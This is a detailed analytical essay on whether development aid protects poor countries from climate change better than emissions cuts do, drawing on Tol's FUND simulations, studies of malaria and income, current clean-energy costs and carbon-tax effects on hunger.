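In Asia, at the 1% rate, both development aid and emissions cuts do harm. In the model, Asian farming gains from warming and from the extra carbon dioxide, which helps crops grow. Faster development moves people out of farming, so they gain less. It also makes heart and lung disease caused by heat more common. Part of what Tol calls higher vulnerability is thus a smaller gain in farming, and part arises because people in richer societies live long enough to develop heart disease. Emissions cuts do less harm than aid at $20, but mainly because a dollar buys so few of them.

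At $20 and a 1% rate, Tol reports a ratio of about 24 for Africa, 64 for South and Southeast Asia and 29 for China. The ratio for Africa means that aid does about 24 times as much good as emissions cuts, but the ratios for the Asian regions mean that aid does about 64 and 29 times as much harm as emissions cuts.

The Asian results are also fragile. In the estimates that Tol fed into the model, the first degree of warming costs South and Southeast Asia 1.9% of its income, yet in the model an extra tonne of carbon benefits the region slightly. By the same estimates, the first degree makes the world about $470 billion a year better off. With a 3% rate of time preference, an extra tonne of carbon benefits the world by $6.59, which implies that emissions should increase, a conclusion few economists would accept today.

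Another difficulty with the rule is that cutting emissions reduces climate damage in every region, while aid to Africa protects only Africans. Someone who wanted to reduce damage everywhere should compare r for Africa with S for the whole world, which is $3.77 at the 1% rate and $19.93 at 0%. The break-even price then rises to about $2.20 per tonne of carbon at the 1% rate, or $6.50 at 0%. Aid to Africa still reduces damage more if cutting emissions costs $20 a tonne, but clearly less if it costs $1.

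### How firm is the African result?

Tol tested the African result in several ways at the $1 price, where the results for aid and emissions cuts are closest. In the baseline at the 1% rate, aid has an advantage of about 1.2 to 1.

He first varied seven assumptions about how development changes vulnerability, moving each by one standard deviation. The advantage never changed by more than a quarter. It disappeared only when air conditioning spread quickly as incomes rose, because the model counts the electricity for extra cooling as climate damage. That choice is debatable because families benefit from cooling they could not afford before, although they do have to pay for the electricity.

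He then made each kind of climate damage 50% larger or smaller. Emissions cuts did better than aid if warming spread malaria and similar diseases much less than expected, or if it caused much more heart and lung disease. Aid reduces the first sort of illness but makes societies more prone to the second.

The last test used eleven scenarios of future growth, technology and emissions. The return on aid ranged from 0.82 to 1.44 times the return on emissions cuts, and cuts had the higher return in only two scenarios. Aid did worse in scenarios where Africa grew fast without it, because aid helps the poorest most. Gates hopes that growth beyond the forecast would prevent still more deaths, though in Tol's model each additional dollar protects less than the one before.

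At $20 per tonne, the same range is roughly 16 to 29. In Tol's central scenario, even if 95% of the aid were lost before it reached recipients, the rest would prevent more climate damage in Africa than the emissions cuts would.

The break-even price would also stay the same if every kind of climate damage doubled, because S and r would both double. But damage that income cannot prevent, such as an ice sheet's collapse, raises S without raising r. A damage curve that steepens with warming also raises S relative to r.

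The average social cost of carbon in Tol's database of published estimates is $411 per tonne of carbon, more than a hundred times the $3.77 in this simulation. As a rough calculation, if Africa bore the same share of this higher cost as in the simulation, S would be about $160 and, with r unchanged, the break-even price would be about $91 per tonne of carbon ($25 per tonne of carbon dioxide). That price is an upper limit, since some of the extra damage would come from harms such as malaria, which development prevents. It is still high enough that the result would depend on which emissions cuts the money bought.

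### How the summaries outran the results

The published abstract of *Emission abatement versus development as strategies to reduce vulnerability to climate change* (2005) states the conclusion more confidently. It describes the hypothesis that aid works better than emissions cuts as "strongly accepted" for Latin America and Africa and "barely rejected" for Asia.

The abstract's claim is fair for Africa if emissions cuts cost close to $20. For Latin America it holds only at the higher price and with some time preference. The abstract mentions neither condition. "Barely rejected" is an odd description of Asia, where a dollar of aid adds up to 41 cents of damage at the 1% rate, though it may refer to how little an extra tonne of emissions affects Asia in the model.

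The abstract then concludes that money meant to protect developing countries from climate change is better spent on reducing their vulnerability than on cutting emissions. The reasoning is that Africa bears $1.46 of the $1.81 in net damage that a tonne of emissions does to the four developing regions, so cutting emissions to help developing countries mostly helps Africa, which would benefit more from aid. This argument holds only if the aid goes to Africa. Donors who divided it by population would send most of it to Asia, where aid increases climate damage in the model.

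Tol did test a transfer shared out by population, but used a broader measure that counted all the effects on welfare. He compared an emissions cut of 10 million tonnes over ten years with cash transfers of $18 million to $38 million, and every developing region was better off with the cash. This supports Schelling's remark that poor countries would clamour for the money, but it does not test the Conjecture, because cash buys many things besides protection from the climate.

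*Climate Policy Versus Development Aid* (Tol, 2007), a policy essay with no new simulation, cites the earlier paper as showing that a dollar spent on development reduces climate impacts "substantially more" than a dollar spent on emissions cuts. It omits the earlier paper's qualifications and doesn't specify a region or price.

The essay is better on where the money comes from. It opens with Jan Feenstra, who ran a Dutch programme that paid poor countries to study adaptation. Researchers in Yemen budgeted for 3,000 sheep, which their extended families would keep while the researchers measured how temperature affected milk and meat. The programme rejected the budget. Tol thought one could hardly blame the Yemenis for caring more about feeding their families.

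According to a study that Tol cites, rich countries were already spending 7% of their development aid on cutting emissions around 2000. Unlike the money for a German wind farm, this money could otherwise have gone to development. Tol also feared that the UN Adaptation Fund, then still small, would pay only for needs that climate change had created. It could then buy bed nets for highlands that malaria might one day reach, but not for lowlands where people were already dying of it. He accepted that this would do no harm if the money were added to existing aid, and admitted that he had no hard data on whether adaptation was displacing other aid.

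The essay's view of costs is out of date. Tol wrote that carbon-free energy was still ten times as expensive as fossil fuel and that renewables would need another fifty years of technical progress. A permit to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide then cost about €20 in Europe, or €73 per tonne of carbon. At that price, aid would have compared even better with emissions cuts than it did at $20. Solar and wind power have since become cheap, and each fall in their price makes emissions cuts compare better with aid.

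### Where extra income reduces damage

Anthoff and Tol approached the Conjecture differently in a 2011 working paper, published in 2012. They used a newer version of FUND with 16 regions to calculate the income elasticity of dollar damage. They gave each region a little more income and recorded how much its climate damage changed at ten dates from 2010 to 2100.

Among regions that climate change harms, the elasticity was negative in only two. In the former Soviet Union it was −0.23 in 2010 and positive by 2020, after a steep fall in deaths from diarrhoea. In sub-Saharan Africa it stayed negative for longer.

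| Sub-Saharan Africa in FUND | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head (1995 dollars) | 606 | 774 | 984 | 1,248 | 1,580 | 5,170 |
| Income elasticity of dollar damage | −0.60 | −0.31 | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

An extra 1% of income in 2010 reduces Africa's climate damage by 0.6%, but by 2040 it increases the damage slightly. Diarrhoea and malaria make up much of the damage at first. They decline as people escape extreme poverty, and farm losses, which grow with income, replace them as a main source of damage.

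Farming has the opposite effect on the elasticity in rich regions. Western Europe's elasticity starts at about 3, because Europeans put a rising value on things like threatened species, and falls to 0.92 by 2100 as farm losses come to dominate.

Sub-Saharan Africa's elasticity stays below 1 throughout the century, so growth lowers the share of its income lost to climate change. Someone concerned with that share could take the same table as support for the vulnerability claim at every date.

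Poverty alone does not produce a negative elasticity in the model. South Asia, which includes Bangladesh, starts out slightly poorer than sub-Saharan Africa, at $580 a head. But in FUND it gains from warming during roughly the first half of the century, so there is no net harm for growth to reduce. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the model about Bangladesh, Schelling's main example. In the version that Hwang and Tol used in 2025, warming still tends to bring relatively large benefits through farming and energy use until the middle of the century.

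Anthoff and Tol describe the African result as strong confirmation of Schelling's Conjecture. That goes too far, because they never compare the cost of extra income with the cost of emissions cuts. They name a preferred policy only where one reduces damage and the other increases it. They prefer development only in regions that gain from warming, where emissions cuts would reduce that gain. For sub-Saharan Africa, they prefer neither policy up to 2030, because both help, and they prefer emissions cuts from 2040.

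They are more careful about growth. Their scenario assumes that sub-Saharan Africa's income rises by about 2.4% a year, and they call such assumptions strong and perhaps questionable. They write that if some regions stay poor all century, small increases in income might well be the best protection.

Poor countries may not grow as fast as the model assumes. *Don't Take Cash From the Poorest Countries*, a post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports that today's low-income countries raised their income per head by only 27% in forty years. At that pace, sub-Saharan Africa would reach the model's 2030 income in about 2090, and growth might go on reducing its dollar damage for most of the century. This exaggerates the delay, because countries that grew quickly have left the low-income group. Hotter weather would also increase farm losses in the meantime. Still,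 development in this model is most valuable as protection in the places where it is failing to happen, which is awkward for optimists about growth.

### Dikes against a rising sea

FUND's results are clearer for sea level rise, where the protection is a specific structure. *The double trade-off between adaptation and mitigation for sea level rise* (Tol, 2007) uses a version of the model with 207 countries and a sea level rise of 66 centimetres by 2100. Without dikes, the Maldives would lose 77% of their land and Bangladesh 10%. With dikes wherever they are worth building, losses of dry land fall by a factor of 10 to 100, and the worst-hit country, Micronesia, loses 7.6% of its land. Even there, the dikes cost less than 1% of national income a year.

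Holding carbon dioxide at 550 parts per million reduces the losses by only about 10%, because the ocean responds slowly. Tol assumed that these emissions cuts would leave every country 3% poorer in 2100. Poorer countries build slightly less protection, which cancels about a tenth of the benefit for dry land on average and at most a quarter. The cuts still help on balance, but much less than dikes do.

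Two assumptions favor dikes over emissions cuts. The simulation assumes that incomes grow very fast, by a factor of 180 in South Asia over the century, so nearly every country can afford full protection by 2025. It also stops in 2100, although the sea keeps rising and the benefit of emissions cuts keeps growing after that. Growth helps to pay for dikes, but they are dedicated adaptation, which somebody still has to decide to build.

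### What the model leaves out

In 2026, Tol called the model behind all three studies crude. It treats aid as a transfer of income, with no option to target health, education or better government, and it leaves out research into things like malaria vaccines or weather insurance.

He thinks this probably biased the 2005 paper against the Conjecture. Cyclone shelters in Bangladesh and bed nets in Africa saved a great many lives, and foreign donors paid for much of both. A model that represents aid only as general income leaves out programmes like these. The original paper had already found that cooling bills and heart disease offset some of the benefit of general aid, and that aid aimed at infectious disease and water would do better.

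Including such programmes would make aid look better, but it would also change the claim, because a bed net protects a child from malaria whether or not the economy grows. If the best version of the Conjecture depends on nets and shelters, it supports choosing the right aid projects more than it supports the idea that growth itself is the best defence.

On the other hand, Tol thinks he was too optimistic in assuming steady progress paid for by donors. Countries need capable governments to protect themselves, and he names Bangladesh, Côte d'Ivoire and Nigeria as countries that lack such governments and are very vulnerable to floods. Money for the Great Green Wall, a belt of vegetation meant to stop the desert spreading in Africa, either disappeared or was spent on the wrong things. The optimistic assumption biases the 2005 result towards the Conjecture.

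His list should also have included catastrophe. Anthoff and Tol admit that they ignored all uncertainty, including unlikely disasters that some economists consider the main reason to worry about climate change. Emissions cuts reduce the chance of such a disaster for everyone, which a clinic can't do, although a richer country may cope better with the aftermath. Leaving catastrophe out therefore favours development by an unknown amount.

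### Tests outside FUND

Nobody appears to have repeated Tol's dollar-for-dollar comparison in another integrated assessment model. The nearest recent attempt is *The economics of climate adaptation optimism*, a working paper by Burgess, Brown and colleagues released in early 2026. It splits the trend in an outcome such as crop yields into a climate effect, a development effect and everything else. The climate effect is the outcome's sensitivity to climate multiplied by the rate of climate change, and the development effect is its sensitivity to income multiplied by the rate of growth. In *Economic development is key to addressing climate change*, Burgess writes that the development effect is usually larger, often by a factor of ten or more.

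This compares two trends rather than two ways to spend a dollar. It also defines adaptation very broadly, as anything that improves an outcome that depends on the climate, whatever its purpose. Brazil's cereal yields have more than tripled in fifty years, and Burgess counts that as progress even though other economists estimate that Brazilian maize and soy have become more sensitive to heat. Development has certainly left Brazilians better fed, but it hasn't reduced climate harm there. If a harvest triples and heat in a hot year still cuts it by the same percentage, farmers lose three times as many tonnes.

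The working paper's conclusion about emissions cuts is conditional. Pielke, one of its co-authors, explains in his summary, *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, that if damage and death rates fall by 0.5% for every 1% rise in income per head, there could be many scenarios in which costly cuts do more harm than good. Timing matters a lot. In Tol's sea level simulation, emissions cuts make countries 3% poorer in 2100. At Pielke's rate, that would raise damage rates by about 1.5%, while the slower rise of the sea lowers losses by about 10%. The cuts therefore reduce losses substantially by 2100, but they would do more harm than good in the first few decades, because the cost comes at once and the sea has hardly responded.

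Burgess and his co-authors still want emissions to reach net zero, and they favour cuts that pay for themselves, such as cheap renewables and better energy efficiency. Their case against costly cuts relies partly on looking at one place at a time. Louisiana could have stopped all its emissions after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 without noticeably reducing its risk from the next hurricane, whereas better levees and warnings did help when Hurricane Ida arrived in 2021. This is a good reason for Louisiana to build levees, but judging the emissions cut would also require adding up its small benefits everywhere else, as with the worldwide value of S.

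The post from the Center for Global Development provides another partial test, using a statistical model by the economists Burke, Hsiang and Miguel. In that model, unrestrained warming cuts world income per head in 2100 by 23%. If poor countries become less sensitive to heat once they pass today's median world income, the loss falls to 15%. This supports the vulnerability claim in a much more pessimistic model than FUND. But warming could also greatly slow the growth that is supposed to provide the protection. In the model's scenario, the median low-income country becomes 43 times richer between 2010 and 2070 without climate change, but only 16 times richer with it.

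The post argues against moving aid from the poorest countries into emissions cuts. Low-income countries produce 2.5% of the world's greenhouse gases, and their economies total $458 billion, small enough for aid to make a real difference. Cutting emissions in developing countries will cost trillions, so the aid money would barely affect the climate. That is plausible, but a small contribution to a huge task can still be good value per dollar. The model doesn't include an estimate of how much growth a dollar of aid buys, so it can't be used to find r.

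## Simulations in which costly emissions cuts raise disease deaths

If an expensive emissions cut slows growth in poor countries, people there stay vulnerable for longer, and the cut may increase the harm it was supposed to prevent. This effect was small in Tol's sea level simulation, because somewhat poorer countries built only slightly fewer dikes. Tol and Dowlatabadi (2001), in *Vector-borne diseases, development & climate change*, found a much bigger effect for malaria and other *vector-borne diseases*, which animals such as mosquitoes and snails pass to people. In their central case, cuts about as deep as the Kyoto Protocol required cause more deaths through lost income than they prevent by slowing warming.

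### From emissions cuts to malaria deaths

The simulation uses a version of FUND with nine regions. Rich countries (the OECD members) cut their carbon dioxide emissions by a fixed percentage every year from 2000 to 2009, and other countries make no cuts. A 1% cut costs the rich countries about 0.02% of GDP, and because the cost rises with the square of the cut, a 3% cut costs about 0.2%.

Trade passes part of this cost on to poor countries. Rich countries buy less oil and, because their incomes fall, less of most other things. For every 1% of income that rich countries lose, Africa loses 2.9% and the Middle East 10%. Latin America loses 0.8% and South and Southeast Asia 0.5%, because cheaper oil and higher sales of energy-intensive goods offset some of their losses. A 3% annual emissions cut in rich countries therefore costs Africa nearly 0.6% of its income each year.

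Lower income then means worse health care. Tol and Dowlatabadi had no data for modelling clinics or mosquito control directly, so they let income stand in for both:

m = α × T^β × [(3,100 − y) / (3,100 − y₁₉₉₀)]^γ

Here m is the number of deaths that warming adds in a region, α is the number that one degree would add at 1990 incomes, T is warming since 1990 and y is income per head in dollars. In the central case β and γ both equal 1, so these deaths rise in proportion to warming and fall in a straight line as income grows. They reach zero at an income of $3,100 per head and stay at zero above it.

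For example, in a region whose income per head was $1,000 in 1990 and is $2,000 now, the term in square brackets is 1,100/2,100, or 0.524. If emissions cuts reduce the region's income by 2%, y falls to $1,960, the term rises to 1,140/2,100, or 0.543, and deaths rise by about 3.6%. To offset that, the cuts would have to reduce warming by about 3.5%.

The same 2% loss would add only 1% to deaths in a region still at $1,000, but 60% in one at $3,000, where few deaths remain. Under the formula, lost income raises deaths by the largest percentage just before a region's deaths from the disease end.

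With population and income frozen at 1990 levels, warming adds about 250,000 deaths a year. Population growth raises the figure to more than 700,000. If incomes grow too, the figure stays below 150,000 and falls to zero by about 2080, when every region has passed the income cut-off. The table shows how emissions cuts change these deaths over the whole century.

| Annual cut by rich countries, 2000–2009 | Without trade losses | With trade losses |
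|---|---|---|
| 1% | down 2% (200,000 lives saved) | down 1% (100,000 lives saved) |
| 3% | down 4% (400,000 lives saved) | up 4% (about 400,000 more deaths) |

Faster emissions cuts turn a net fall in disease deaths into a net rise because their costs grow faster than their benefits. Raising the rate of cuts from 1% to 3% a year doubles the number of lives saved by slower warming. But trade losses add about 1 percentage point to deaths at 1% and 8 points at 3%, close to the ninefold increase expected if costs rise with the square of the rate. The two effects probably cancel at a little under 2% a year.

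Tol and Dowlatabadi also found that the change in deaths is roughly proportional to the size of the trade losses. Halving those losses would bring the change in deaths in the 3% case to about zero, so the sign change holds only if poor countries lose more than about half as much income as the simulation assumes.

The economic loss must also outlast the cuts to have much effect on the century's total deaths, because most of the deaths from warming come after 2010. If ten yearly losses of 0.6% add up and never reverse, Africa ends the decade 5% to 6% poorer, which is enough to matter. Much of the effect disappears if African economies catch up afterwards.

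The simulation counts only the deaths that warming adds, but a poorer Africa would also be worse at fighting the malaria it already has. Tol and Dowlatabadi say that including those deaths would seriously weaken the case for cutting emissions. They also point out that even a 1% annual cut is an expensive way to prevent these diseases, at roughly $250,000 per life saved without trade losses and $450,000 with them, although it has other benefits.

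The US National Science Foundation and Carnegie Mellon University supported the research. The paper also discloses grants from the Electric Power Research Institute, ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute. The authors call their results "only a first cut at the problem". The oil industry had an interest in the conclusion, which doesn't make the arithmetic wrong but is a good reason to check the assumptions that produce the sign change.

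### The 450 ppm target

Tol (2005), in *The Benefits of Greenhouse Gas Emission Reduction*, a working paper from April of that year, looked for a similar effect across all the kinds of damage in FUND. He ran the model with five ceilings on greenhouse gases, from 850 down to 450 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent, and recorded the damage in each region's worst year. Damage to farms, coasts and other things with a market price mostly kept falling as the ceiling came down. *Non-market damage*, which includes illness, death and lost species, did not. Between 550 and 450 ppm its peak rose in seven of the 16 regions, including these four:

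| Peak non-market damage, % of GDP | No cuts | 550 ppm | 450 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.66 | 4.67 | 4.92 |
| Former Soviet Union | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| South Asia | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| South America | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Tol gives two reasons. Very deep cuts slow growth, so people stay poor for longer and more of them die of malaria and diarrhoea. The cuts also reduce sulphur dioxide, which is released by burning coal and oil and forms particles that reflect sunlight and cool the region below. When the burning stops, the particles soon wash out of the air while the carbon dioxide stays, so the region warms for a time.

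Of the two causes of the extra deaths, only slower growth supports the idea that costly climate policy makes people more vulnerable. The loss of sulphur cooling makes the hazard worse, and would do so even if the cuts were free. Tol doesn't say how much each contributes to the 450 ppm results, but he blames slower growth for the rise in deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, which has few sulphur emissions to cut. In extra runs with a 650 ppm ceiling and other growth scenarios, he attributes a rise in South Asia to the cost of the cuts and one in the former Soviet Union to lost sulphur cooling. FUND leaves out the lives that cleaner air would save.

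Africa's worst year is a strange basis for judging the 450 ppm ceiling, because it comes early in the century, when the cuts already cost money but have barely changed the climate. Over the whole simulation, the ceiling adds about $0.1 trillion to sub-Saharan Africa's non-market damage, in present value, but prevents $1.1 trillion of market damage, so total climate damage there falls. The stronger objection to the ceiling is that the region's emissions cuts cost it $16.9 trillion.

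That cost depends on FUND's assumptions about how expensive deep cuts are. In the least carbon-intensive region, cutting emissions by 10% in 2003 costs 1.57% of GDP. An 80% cut costs about 64 times as much, or 100% of GDP, which is why Tol writes that it would "completely ruin its economy". The model has no *backstop technology*, a carbon-free energy source available in unlimited amounts at a fixed average cost. With a backstop, the cost of replacing each further tonne of fossil fuel would stop rising.

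The target is also out of date, because carbon dioxide itself peaks at 406 ppm in that run and the real atmosphere passed that level around 2017.

Tol also tried a gentler policy, in which regions start cutting emissions only after their income passes a threshold such as $5,000 a head. Peak non-market damage did not rise anywhere. But none of those runs came close to the 450 ppm ceiling, so they don't show whether exempting poor countries would have prevented the rise.

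### Trade, income and compensation

All the trade losses in the 2001 simulation come from a 1997 draft paper by Babiker, Maskus and Rutherford. Of the other studies that Tol and Dowlatabadi name, one supported the draft, two found smaller losses, and one found that countries outside the OECD gained slightly. Tol and Dowlatabadi therefore chose an estimate from the pessimistic end of the range. If poor countries gained slightly instead, the 3% cut would save lives.

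The $3,100 cut-off has a shakier basis. It comes from a regression of disease deaths on income in the Middle East, Latin America, and South and Southeast Asia. Tol and Dowlatabadi left out China, where mortality was too low to fit the line, and Africa, where it was too high. Yet they apply the resulting formula to Africa, which has 86% of the malaria deaths that a degree of warming adds in their model. To allow for this, they raised the standard deviation of the cut-off from $260 to $1,000.

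Martens and McMichael (2001), in *Vector-borne diseases, development and climate change*, a comment printed with the paper, doubted that national income can serve as a proxy for health care at all. A simple regression of disease on income doesn't separate the effect of poverty from that of heat. Costa Rica and Cuba were poorer than Brazil but had better health. Foreign donors pay for many malaria programmes, for example in Vietnam, so a fall in national income would shrink those programmes only if the donors also cut back because their own economies had slowed.

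Martens and McMichael add that malaria causes poverty as well as resulting from it. *Climate, Development and Malaria* (Tol 2002) includes this effect in the FUND model. In the model, the extra malaria from warming lowers income per person in sub-Saharan Africa in 2200 by about $700, from about $17,000. Emissions cuts would therefore offset a little of the income loss they cause in the 2001 simulation. Warming reverses African growth in the model only if growth is slow to begin with and malaria harms it at least four times as much as Tol's best guess.

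Tol, Ebi and Yohe (2006), in *Infectious Disease, Development, and Climate Change*, tried to represent health care more directly. They estimated how infant mortality varies with income, literacy and extreme poverty across 49 countries, then assumed that malaria deaths follow infant mortality. In their simulation of Nigeria in 2100, warming alone adds about 40,000 malaria deaths a year, or almost 100,000 with population growth. Development cuts that to slightly more than 1,000. So the large protective effect of growth doesn't depend on the $3,100 cut-off.

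This result depends on a lot of growth. In the scenario, Nigerians become 30 times richer within a century, yet their malaria deaths from warming still rise to eight times the 2000 level by 2035 before falling. With the same growth rates, such deaths in Ethiopia and Niger are still more than four times their 2000 level in 2100. Tol and colleagues conclude that development is a better response to infectious disease than emissions cuts, but they warn against relying on growth alone, because direct measures such as bed nets could save many people sooner.

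Their study leaves out the cost of cutting emissions, so it can't confirm the sign change, but it helps show how uncertain the income effect is. If income alone drives malaria, a 1% rise in income reduces deaths by 0.85% on one estimate and by 2.65% on another. A 2% income loss would then raise deaths by 1.7% or 5.5%, compared with 3.6% in the worked case above.

In the 2001 simulation, emissions cuts by rich countries lower incomes in poor countries, and the rich countries pay no compensation. Tol and Dowlatabadi calculate that full compensation would raise the cost to rich countries by about 80%. For a 3% annual emissions cut, they would pay almost 0.4% of GDP a year instead of 0.2%. The extra deaths would disappear if the money reached the people who had lost income, which is far from certain. Compensation matters just as much in models where carbon taxes cause hunger.

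### What emissions cuts cost now

Both simulations take their costs mainly from a 1996 review by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Clean energy has become far cheaper since then. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) reported in *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025) that in 2024 solar power cost on average 41% less than the cheapest fossil alternative, and onshore wind 53% less. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reported that in 2025 solar stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour and onshore wind fell to $33. The long fall in prices is levelling off, though, and hydropower and geothermal energy became more expensive.

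Cheap solar power alone is not a backstop because panels produce nothing at night, but storage brings it closer. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'* (2026) reports that plants combining solar, wind and batteries in sunny and windy regions increasingly supply power around the clock at prices competitive with fossil fuels. In China, solar with storage already costs less than new coal or gas, according to Energy-Storage.news' *IRENA*. Cheap clean electricity does less to cut emissions from cement, aviation or cattle.

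Cost estimates for whole economies have fallen too. Lempriere (2026), in *CCC*, reports that the Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government, expects net zero to cost the UK less than 0.2% of GDP a year. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Costs Less Than One Fossil Fuel Shock, UK’s CCC Says* (2026) gives the committee's estimate as about £4 billion of extra spending a year until 2050.

In the 2001 simulation, Western Europe pays slightly more than 0.2% of GDP a year to cut emissions by 3% a year. At that pace, it would still emit nearly half as much after 25 years. Eliminating 95% of its emissions in that time would require cuts of about 11% a year, at a cost of around 3% of GDP. The committee's estimate is less than a tenth of that. The comparison is rough, because extra spending is not the same as lost GDP, but the gap is very large.

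The IPCC's 2022 report, quoted by Euronews (2022), found that holding warming to 2°C would leave world GDP in 2050 "just a few percentage points lower" than under existing policies, before counting any benefit from a cooler climate. A loss of 3% over three decades is about 0.1% a year, and world GDP at least doubles in that time. Zero Carbon Analytics' *IPCC AR6 WGIII Investing in a net zero economy* (2022) notes that the effect of limiting warming on GDP varies widely between regions.

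At these costs, the sign change at 3% would probably disappear for most poor countries. Halving their losses is enough to remove it, and an emissions cut of that size in rich countries should now cost much less than half what the simulation assumes.

Oil exporters are the exception. Africa loses so much in the simulation partly because Nigeria and Libya sell less oil, and they would sell less even if rich countries replaced it cheaply. In that case, multiplying Europe's small cost by 2.9 would understate the damage in Nigeria, while countries that import oil might gain.

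Poor countries could still suffer from cutting their own emissions. Leaving trade aside, Tol and Dowlatabadi found in 2001 that a 1% emissions cut by Africa raised African deaths by 0.15%, while a 1% cut by the United States and Canada lowered African deaths by 0.18%. A solar farm costs little to run but a lot to build, and IRENA warns that financing is a growing problem where capital is scarce. A government that had to borrow at high interest to meet an emissions target might well have less money left for clinics.

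### Newer malaria projections

Cheaper emissions cuts reduce the harm in the 2001 calculation, but newer research on malaria also reduces the benefit of those cuts. Tol and Dowlatabadi assumed that each degree of warming adds the same number of deaths. In *The past and future impact of climate change on childhood malaria*, Carlson, Carleton and colleagues (2026) used 50,425 infection surveys from sub-Saharan Africa between 1900 and 2016 to test how malaria responds to temperature. Infection peaks at about 25°C and declines on either side. Warming therefore brings malaria to cool highlands and to southern Africa, but reduces it in West Africa, which is often already too hot for it.

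They estimate that climate change had added about 1 case per 1,000 children by 2010–2014, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 fewer to 6 more. By 2100 they project 1 fewer case per 1,000 with low emissions and 20 fewer with very high emissions. On these central estimates, even a free emissions cut would leave Africa with more malaria than no cut, for reasons unrelated to growth. Cooler regions would benefit from a cut, however. Holding warming below 2°C rather than letting it reach 3°C would prevent about 5 cases per 1,000 children in southern Africa and in the East African highlands, though both intervals include zero.

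These effects are all small compared with what people have achieved against malaria. Since 1900, the infection rate among African children has fallen from 40% to 24%, which Carlson and colleagues attribute to health care, mosquito nets, mosquito control and economic development. This supports the view that adaptive capacity matters more than climate for malaria, but it doesn't show how much of the fall came from income.

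Other projections are worse. *Climate Change Favors African Malaria Vector Mosquitoes* projects that Africa will become more suitable for three of the main mosquito species that carry malaria, putting another 200 million people at risk. But this study measures where mosquitoes can live, whereas Carlson and colleagues measured infection.

Extreme weather may matter more than temperature for malaria deaths. *Climate change could lead to 500,000 'additional' malaria deaths in Africa* (Tandon, 2026) describes a study by Symons and colleagues that projects 532,000 extra malaria deaths in Africa over 25 years. In the projection, changes in mosquito habitat raise cases by only 0.12%. Floods and cyclones cause 93% of the extra deaths by wrecking houses, washing away nets and cutting people off from treatment.

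That is about 21,000 deaths a year, compared with 610,000 malaria deaths worldwide in 2024. Emissions cuts could prevent only some of the 21,000, because Symons and colleagues compare their scenario with a world in which warming stops immediately. They recommend giving community health workers extra supplies before severe weather arrives, which would help within a season.

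## Simulations in which carbon taxes raise hunger and poverty

Besides slowing growth, emissions cuts can hurt poor families more directly if a carbon tax makes food expensive. In *Risk of increased food insecurity under stringent global climate change mitigation policy*, Hasegawa, Fujimori and colleagues (2018) used eight models of world farming to compare how warming and emissions cuts would affect food supplies by 2050. In most of the models, strong cuts put more people at risk of hunger than warming did.

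### How the tax reaches food prices

The models cover three possible futures: one of sustainable development, one that continues past trends, and one of rivalry between regions. The main results come from the second, in which world GDP triples between 2010 and 2050. Hasegawa and colleagues ran each future with today's climate, with warming of 2.7°C by 2100 and no climate policy, and with emissions cuts that hold warming to about 2°C. The cuts come from a single worldwide tax on greenhouse gas emissions, including those from farms.

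The tax raises food prices in three ways. Farmers pay for the methane from their cattle and rice fields and for the nitrous oxide from their fertiliser. The tax also covers the carbon released by clearing forest for new fields, so farmland becomes scarcer and rents go up. Finally, energy companies buy more bioenergy crops to avoid the tax on coal and oil, and these crops compete with food for land.

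Meat and milk prices rise more than those of staple crops. The tax also burdens farmers in poor countries most, because their animals produce little meat and milk for the methane they emit. Developing countries produce 75% of the world's emissions from cattle, sheep and other ruminants but only half of its milk and beef. Their emissions, and therefore the tax, are about three times as high per litre of milk or kilo of beef as in rich countries.

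Hasegawa and colleagues count people as at risk of hunger if they get too few calories for at least a year. They estimate the number from a country's average food supply, how unequally people share it and the minimum they need. A small change in the average can change the estimate a lot. Suppose people in a country eat 2,700 kilocalories a day on average, with a standard deviation of 25%, and need at least 1,850. About 7.9% of them are at risk of hunger. If the average falls by 110 kilocalories, or 4%, the share rises to 10.7%. But if the standard deviation also falls to 20%, because people share the food more equally, only 5.5% are at risk. How a government uses the revenue from a carbon tax can therefore affect hunger as much as the tax itself.

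The table gives the results for 2050 in the middle future, compared with a world that keeps today's climate. The ranges show how much the results differ between models.

| | 2.7°C by 2100, no climate policy | 2°C by 2100, with the carbon tax |
|---|---|---|
| More people at risk of hunger | 24 million (2 to 56 million) | 78 million (0 to 170 million) |
| Less food per person per day | 45 kcal (2 to 68) | 110 kcal (8 to 170) |

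The 78 million includes people harmed by the warming that still occurs, though the tax accounts for most of the increase. Hasegawa and colleagues left one of the eight models out of these figures because in that model people never eat less when prices rise.

They warn readers not to conclude that climate policy generally does more harm than good. They want governments to design it carefully and add safety nets for the regions it hurts. Sulser (2018), a co-author, wrote that the finding holds "at least until mid-century" and should not overshadow the paper's other messages.

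### Stopping the clock in 2050

The choice of year favours the future without climate policy. By 2050 the tax is already high, but most of the 0.7°C difference in warming between the two futures comes later. Warming in the future without climate policy is also rather mild, since most of the models project higher emissions without such policy than the 2.7°C path allows.

A later end date would not necessarily reverse the result, because the effect of the added decades depends on whether poor countries grow. In related work with one of the models, hunger almost disappears after 2050 in the middle future, with or without strong emissions cuts, because incomes keep rising. As in Schelling's argument, few people would still be poor enough for the extra warming to push them into hunger when it arrived. In the future of rival regions, however, almost 1.5 billion people are at risk of hunger in 2100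 even with warming held to 2°C, so extra damage to harvests could do enormous harm.

In April 2020 Hayek, McDermid and Jamieson published a critique, *An appeal to cost undermines food security risks of delayed mitigation*. Hasegawa, Fujimori and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal. They understood the main criticism to be that their study would discourage emissions cuts, and wrote, "Nowhere in our paper do we suggest that delaying mitigation efforts is an option".

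The critics also objected that the models use average climate conditions. The reply concedes much of this. The crop models used daily weather, but the economic models received yields averaged over thirty years, which smooths out bad harvests and misses hail and storm damage. Famines tend to follow bad years, so the 24 million is probably too low. But the 2°C future would also have bad harvests, perhaps almost as many by 2050. Including them would raise the figures in both columns of the table, and it is hard to say how much of the gap would close.

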